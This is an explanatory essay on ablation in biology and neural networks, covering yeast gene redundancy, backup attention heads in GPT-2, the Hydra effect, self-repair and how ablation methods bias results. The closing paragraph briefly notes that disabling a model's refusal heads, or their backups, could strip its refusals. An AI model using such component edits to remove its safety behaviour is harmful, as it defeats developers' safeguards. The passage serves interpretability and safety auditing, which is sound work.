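### Finding an effect for everything

All these cases are reasons to try more conditions. Taken too far, this makes the question trivial, because a researcher who tries enough conditions and accepts a small enough effect can find a "function" for anything.

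Turco and colleagues called an effect strong if a strain's result was more than three standard deviations from the most typical result in that screen. Virtually every gene had at least one strong effect, and they took this as support for the idea that no gene is truly dispensable. But if results varied at random and followed a bell curve, 0.27 per cent of them would lie that far out. A gene with no function would have about 14 strong effects in 5,000 screens.

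The tenth of genes with the fewest strong effects had them in less than 0.3 per cent of screens, about what chance alone would give. This comparison is rough because many of the screens don't follow a bell curve. Still, one strong effect in thousands of screens is hardly evidence that a gene is indispensable. The evidence is stronger for genes with such effects in more than 4.5 per cent of screens, which Turco and colleagues found were also more likely to have counterparts in more complex organisms.

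The simplest protection is to require stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual threshold by the number of tests. For 418 experiments, a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.00012, and a gene that does nothing then has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing the threshold in any of them. This makes real but small effects easier to miss. To keep an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of a given size, a researcher would need about 2.8 times as much data for each condition.

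Another protection is to compare the results with what a random arrangement would produce. In their 2010 analysis, Hillenmeyer and colleagues studied 215 groups of proteins that work together, called complexes. They counted a complex as essential in a condition if deleting at least 80 per cent of its genes, one at a time, significantly slowed growth. They then shuffled the genes among the complexes 10,000 times, counting again after each shuffle. In 40 per cent of the 418 conditions, the real arrangement had more essential complexes than any of the shuffled ones.

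By chance alone, this should hardly ever happen in even one condition. The complexes also made biological sense. When the yeast grew with cisplatin, a drug that damages DNA, the essential complexes included several that repair DNA. This is much better evidence than the 97 per cent figure that many genes have functions that appear only under stress, although it doesn't prove it for every gene.

Researchers can also repeat the experiment. Berkeley Lab's *Analysis Procedure* describes a rule that required yeast cultures to score highly in both repeats. The score was the negative natural logarithm of the likelihood of seeing the result in ordinary broth, so the lowest cut-off, 20, corresponds to about 2 in a billion. That figure depends heavily on the assumptions behind it, which is a good reason to require a second experiment.

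Laboratories that repeat the same experiment often get different results. Giaever and Nislow report that three searches for genes needed in respiration shared 176 genes, about half of those found in each. Turco and colleagues found more agreement among eight screens of growth on glycerol, which also requires respiration. On average, 71 per cent of the defective strains found in one screen appeared in at least five of the eight. Some effects hold even in yeast with different ancestry. According to *The impact of the genetic background on gene deletion phenotypes*, deleting the gene *PDR5*, whose protein carries substances across the cell membrane, made all four strains tested sensitive to the poison cycloheximide.

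A part can matter under many more conditions than it has functions. Turco and colleagues found that yeast strains unable to make the amino acid tryptophan, or the substance from which cells make it, were sensitive to 1,138 chemicals. The researchers think that the chemicals interfere with how yeast takes in or uses tryptophan, so a cell that can't make its own runs short. Similarly, an attention head that helps with French novels, contracts and recipes may have only one function, helping with French.

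With trained networks, researchers also need to decide how large an effect must be to count as a function. Ablating an active neuron nearly always changes the loss a little, perhaps in the seventh decimal place, and measurement error is so small that even this change is a real effect. If any change counted, nearly every neuron that ever fires would have a function.

She therefore has to decide how large an effect would matter, preferably before she looks. She also needs a control. Suppose removing a neuron raises the loss on legal documents by 0.0001, and removing other neurons from the same layer typically does the same. The neuron has some effect on those documents, but she has no reason to think it has a special role in legal language.

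The choice of documents can still make a neuron appear to have an effect by chance. If a researcher tests a neuron on 418 kinds of text, and it makes no average difference on any of them, a few samples will happen to contain documents on which it helped. The largest of the 418 measured effects will typically be about three standard errors from zero, which would look convincing if she reported it alone. She can check it by measuring that effect again on new documents of the same kind. If the first result was due to chance, the second should be close to zero.

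## Whether other parts cover for the one removed

A component may do something even if ablating it on every kind of text produces no visible change, because another component can make up for the loss.

When one of a pair of organs is removed, the other can cover for it. Surgeons can remove a healthy kidney from a living donor, and the remaining kidney grows and filters more blood, until it does roughly two-thirds of what the pair did together. The donor usually stays well, but this doesn't show that the removed kidney was idle. Most people also have four parathyroid glands, and one is usually enough to control the calcium in the blood. A physiologist who removed only one gland from each animal could test all four positions and never see the convulsions that follow the loss of all four glands.

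### Duplicate genes in yeast

Each yeast strain in the deletion collection lacks a single gene, so the strains can't show whether a second gene hid the loss. Many yeast genes do have a duplicate, partly because an ancestor of the species copied its whole genome about 100 million years ago. In *Pervasive and Persistent Redundancy among Duplicated Genes in Yeast*, Dean, Davis and colleagues (2008) deleted the genes in 201 duplicate pairs, first each gene alone and then both together, and measured how fast the yeast grew in rich broth.

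If two genes act independently, the effects of losing them should multiply. Suppose yeast grows at 95 per cent of its normal rate without one gene and at 90 per cent without the other. Without both, it should grow at 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5 per cent. If it grows more slowly than that, each gene was covering for the other when only one was missing.

Dean and colleagues found this in 69 pairs, or 34 per cent. In 49 of them, the yeast survived the loss of either gene but not of both. Among 90 pairs of unrelated genes, two showed the pattern, about as many as chance would produce. The 34 per cent is probably a little high, because the researchers left out 32 pairs in which losing one of the genes alone was fatal. If none of those qualified, the share would be 30 per cent.

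A duplicate may cover for its partner only in some conditions. *Why are essential genes essential?* describes the yeast genes *BDF1* and *BDF2*. Deleting either has no apparent effect in ordinary conditions, and deleting both is lethal. But yeast without *BDF1* is sensitive to salt, unless researchers make it produce extra *BDF2* protein.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) came across a similar effect in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 144 attention heads. Their paper, *Interpretability in the Wild*, examines how the model chooses the next word when a sentence mentions that Mary and John visited a shop and then breaks off at "John gave a drink to". They found three heads that copy "Mary" to the output, and called them name mover heads. They measured performance by subtracting the model's score for "John" from its score for "Mary". The gap averaged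 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one (e³·⁵⁶).

They then ablated all three heads at once, replacing each head's output with its average on similar sentences that contained three unrelated names. To their surprise, the gap shrank by only 5 per cent, so the right name was still about 29 times as likely as the wrong one. Other heads were now supplying the right name, and the researchers called the eight with the largest direct influence backup name mover heads.

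Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how much of the damage the backups offset. On their sentences, removing the three main heads reduced the gap from 2.57 to 2.29, a loss of 0.28. When they also held the eight backups at their original outputs, so that the backups could not respond, the gap shrank by a further 0.57, for a total loss of 0.85. The backups' response had therefore offset about two-thirds of the loss.

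### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind found the same kind of compensation between whole layers. They gave a 7-billion-weight model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, then recorded how much each later layer raised or lowered the score of the model's original answer.

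After some ablations, a later attention layer raised that score more than it had before. The researchers called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off, though they admitted that the model recovers less well than the Hydra did.

Later feed-forward layers also responded to the removal. Many of them lower the score of the leading answer in the intact model, and they lowered it less once the attention layer had stopped raising it. Suppose an attention layer adds 10 to a score and a later layer responds by subtracting 7. Removing the attention layer removes the subtraction too, so the score falls by 3 instead of 10, although no other component has taken over the attention layer's work. In the middle of the model, the two kinds of response together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score.

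Wang and colleagues suspected that backups come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. McGrath and colleagues said they had disproved this, because they found compensation in a model trained without dropout. Their result shows that dropout isn't necessary for compensation, but dropout may still have encouraged compensation in GPT-2.

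### How complete the repair is

Both groups had used one narrow kind of prompt. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single heads on a million tokens of general text, mainly in the Pythia models. They calculated each head's direct effect, which is how much its own output raises the score of the correct next token. They compared this with how far the score fell when they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text. If a head's direct effect is 0.5 and the score falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3.

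"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" found that when an attention head was removed, repair occurred in many of the later layers of several models, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's original effect, so the model did better without the head. For some heads with large direct effects, the size of the effect was not clearly related to the damage from removal.

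Part of the repair came from the normalisation step, which divides the final vector by its length. Suppose that vector has two numbers and the score of the correct word depends only on the first. One head adds (2, 0) and everything else adds (2, 3). The sum, (4, 3), has length 5, so the first number becomes 0.8 after normalisation. Without the head, the vector is (2, 3). Dividing it by 5 would reduce the first number to 0.4, but its length is only about 3.6, so the first number falls to 0.55 and normalisation undoes nearly two-fifths of the drop.

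Rushing and Nanda estimated that normalisation restores an average of about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on the tokens where the head matters most. Elsewhere in the paper they describe the figure as a share of the repair, which is a different quantity. They set values below zero to zero and values above 100 per cent to 100, and warned against treating the result as precise.

Small numbers of neurons accounted for much of the remaining compensation. In one test on Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most, out of 11,008 in the last layer, restored at least a tenth of the removed head's direct effect more than 40 per cent of the time. In Pythia, different neurons tended to compensate on different prompts, so a list of the neurons that back up one head might be very long.

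### Overlap, backup or artefact

If a network's score holds up after an attention head is removed, other components may have been doing the same work all along, as a second kidney does. A component that had been idle may also have started doing the work once the head was gone. Or nothing may have taken over, and the ablation itself may have disturbed the network in a way that happened to keep the score up.

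DeLuna, Springer and colleagues (2010), in *Need-Based Up-Regulation of Protein Levels*, found that when some yeast genes are missing, yeast makes more protein from their duplicates, but only in conditions where it needs that protein's activity to survive.

The backup heads in GPT-2 don't fit either description neatly. Gong and colleagues found that together they already added 0.57 to the gap between the names in the intact model, and this rose to 1.68 after the main heads were removed. The name "backup" describes what these heads do on one kind of sentence, and Rushing and Nanda add that on more general text they sometimes copy names while the main heads are still in place.

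Removing the second head alone may have no effect, whether it overlaps with the first or is an idle backup. Gong and colleagues used a more informative test, removing the first head while holding the second at its original output. If performance holds up, the second head was already supplying enough, and if it falls, the second head had been changing its output in response to the loss. They also fixed the normalisation at its original values to check whether the effect was an artefact of it. The GPT-2 backups still showed about 80 per cent of the increase in their importance, so normalisation can't explain most of it.

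Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, doubt that backups switch on at all. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion weights that judged statements true or false. In each, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers changed the signal from these core neurons gradually and measured how much other components helped or hindered the correct verdict. They described each component's contribution as

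E = a + gλ

where λ is the strength of the core signal. It is 1 in normal running, 0 when the signal is absent, and −1 when it has the value belonging to the opposite verdict. The constants a and g are fixed for each component, apart from a small adjustment to a for true and false statements.

Suppose a is 1 and g is −3. The component normally contributes −2, which works against the verdict. With the core signal gone, it contributes 1. Its contribution is the same linear function of the core signal in both cases, though a researcher who saw only these two results might say that the component had switched on to help. If a were 3, its normal contribution would be exactly zero, and it would look idle in an ordinary ablation even though it was responding to the core signal.

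Of the 81 components that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those had a negative slope, making them "counterweights". Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the results at strengths in between fairly well, which is good evidence against a sudden switch in these components. But the researchers tested one task, and chose components whose weights already linked them to words about truth or falsity. In GPT-2's name task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule, so it may not cover every backup. They attributed at most 4.5 per cent of the change they checked to normalisation. This is far less than Rushing and Nanda estimated, perhaps because swapping a neuron's signal for its opposite does not necessarily shorten the running vector.

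### What each method of ablation assumes

Researchers who remove a component by setting its output to zero assume that zero means "no contribution" to the later layers. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for a model. If a neuron outputs 6 for true statements and 4 for false ones, the neutral value is 5, and zero is far beyond the value for "false". On the scale that Ahmad and colleagues use, setting the neuron to zero on a true statement gives a signal strength of −5, a strong signal for the wrong verdict. On a false statement it gives +5, which strengthens the signal for the correct verdict. The same ablation could therefore harm the model's performance on half the statements and improve it on the other half.

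Using the average assumes that it carries no information about the particular text and that the network can process it normally. In this example the average is 5, which is neutral, but the neuron never outputs 5 on a real statement. The choice of texts also matters. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three different names, because an average over their original sentences would have preserved the information that one name appeared twice.

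Resampling replaces the component's output with its output on another text, so the new value is one the component does produce. However, this not only removes information but also adds information about the other text, which may conflict with the rest of the vector. For example, if a head marks text as French or English, a value taken from an English page will mark a French page as English. The network may then do worse than it would with no mark.

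Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this second kind of harm "spoofing" and the loss of information "deletion". To reduce spoofing, they searched for the constant output that does the least damage. No other replacement chosen without regard to the text can do less damage on average, because its average damage is the average for the constants it draws from, and none of those does less damage than the best one.

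Li and Janson tried this on GPT-2 small's name task. For the median component, substituting the best constant did 11 per cent as much damage as substituting zero, 33 per cent as much as substituting the average, and 18 per cent as much as resampling. Most of the damage in the ordinary ablations therefore came from the value researchers had put in. But Li and Janson chose each constant to suit this one task, so it could preserve something useful that all the sentences had in common.

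Ablation can also hide a head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda set the output of a head in the last layer of a small model to zero, and the correct word's score sometimes rose even though the head had been helping to raise it. No later head or neuron could have compensated, so the rise must have come from normalisation. They recommend either holding the normalisation fixed or avoiding zero ablation.

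### Two heads, either of which is enough

Suppose one model answers a certain kind of question correctly whenever head A or head B is working, and another does so only when both are working.

| Heads left in place | Accuracy if either is enough | Accuracy if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 100 per cent | 100 per cent |
| A only | 100 per cent | 0 |
| B only | 100 per cent | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

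In the first model, one researcher removes A and reports no effect, and another removes B and reports the same. Both reports are correct, but if someone concludes from them that the model can work without both parts and deletes them, accuracy falls from 100 per cent to zero.

Researchers can find some of these cases without removing pairs of heads. They run the model on altered text, so that neither head carries the right information, then replace one head's output with its output on the original text. In the first model, restoring either head brings accuracy back to 100 per cent, which shows that either is enough on its own. In the second model, restoring one head does not improve accuracy.

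*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that removing and restoring a component measure different things whenever its effect depends on the rest of the network. For the name task in GPT-2 medium, the correlation between the two methods' rankings of the heads was only 0.15, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Restoring can also miss heads that matter. In GPT-2 small, it gave almost no importance to the heads that detect a repeated name, because those heads matter only when others are working too.

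Replacing the outputs of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small reduced the gap between its scores for the right and wrong names by 3.68, while replacing only the 26 heads in the known circuit reduced it by 4.7. With the circuit replaced, the other 118 heads must therefore have favoured the wrong name on balance.

### Searching for joint effects

Llama 2 7B has 1,024 attention heads, which form 523,776 pairs and about 178 million triples. At one second per test, one machine could test every pair in six days, but every triple would take more than five years and every group of four about 1,400 years. Even GPT-2 small, with 144 heads, has too many combinations for a complete search. Its three name movers and eight backups make a group of eleven, and there are about 9 quadrillion possible groups of that size.

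*Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019) shows how misleading it can be to remove one part at a time. The paper tested an English-to-French translation model whose encoder, the part that processes the English sentence, has 96 attention heads. Only eight of them significantly changed translation quality when removed alone, and in half of those cases the translations improved.

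The score compares the model's translations with human ones, and the intact model got 36.05. When only a fifth of the encoder's heads were left, the score fell to around 30. If the effects simply added, removing all 96 heads would have raised the score by about 2.6 points, the sum of the changes from removing each head alone.

Michel and colleagues also ranked all of a model's heads by how sensitive the loss was to each, and removed them in that order. They could remove about 20 per cent of the heads from the translation model, and 40 per cent from BERT, a model for classifying text, before performance dropped sharply. The sharp drop could mean that the heads had been covering for one another, but it could also have happened because removing many at once put the network in a state that never occurred in training.

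Removing random groups of heads can make a circuit seem more complete than it is. Wang and colleagues tested whether they had found the whole circuit by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, then comparing the two. They found little difference when they removed random groups or groups of similar heads. But when they built up groups one head at a time, always adding the head that widened the difference most, the difference reached 3.09, or 87 per cent of the model's original gap between the names.

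Gong and colleagues remove a set of heads already known to matter, then test every other head again to find any whose removal does more damage than before. With three known heads in a model of 1,024, this would take only about 2,000 runs, or a little over half an hour at one second each.

In GPT-2 small, the method ranked a known backup above another head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best tested method that examines only the intact model. The figure fell to 40 per cent when the first step was to remove other groups of three heads whose loss did similar damage, so the result depended on removing the right heads. On other tasks, the ranking agreed only weakly with measured repair (an average correlation of 0.12). The method also can't find a component's backup unless someone thinks to remove that component.

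Another approach is to test some pairs of parts and predict the results for the rest. In *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, Tomaszewski (2026) built a small network with known pairs of interchangeable parts. Testing 56 pairs instead of 4 more than halved the error in predicting untested removals. The method identified the interchangeable parts well, but not the parts that worked only in combination.

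Testing components in pairs can still miss effects that need three or more. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) calculates that, for a simple class of formulas, changing one component at a time cannot detect 30 per cent of the possible ways that two components could combine, and 71 per cent of the ways that five could. These shares match the proportion of terms in a cubic formula that involve more than one quantity, which is 3 of 10 for two quantities and 40 of 56 for five.

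### Does a pure backup have a function?

A component that makes no difference while another is working has no function when the network runs normally. It has a causal-role function only relative to the network's ability to cope with losing the other. But nobody removes heads from a model in ordinary use, and McGrath and colleagues say that protection against such a loss looks like "a waste of parameters". They conjecture that training may sometimes break components by accident, in which case backups would help the network while it learns.

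Biologists have a similar puzzle about duplicate genes. *Paralog dependency indirectly affects the robustness of human cells* explains that protection against mutations is too small an advantage for natural selection to keep a duplicate for that reason alone, unless mutations are very frequent or the population is very large. Most duplicates that cover for each other probably survive because they also do something else. The same may be true of GPT-2's backup heads, which copy names in other kinds of text.

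Someone compressing a model can delete a pure backup, as long as she keeps the component it backs up. She should then retest the remaining components, because she tested them earlier with the backup in place. The gain in speed can be worthwhile. Removing half of BERT's attention heads made it up to 17.5 per cent faster when it processed many texts at once, but made little difference when it processed one at a time.

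A safety auditor also has to consider what happens if a component fails or someone changes it. If a developer disables the heads that help a model write malicious software, the model may keep some of the ability if other heads can partly take over, and further training might restore the rest. A backup can also be valuable. If one group of heads makes a model refuse dangerous requests and a second group can take over, deleting the second group may not change any test result, but disabling the first group later will then remove the refusals altogether.
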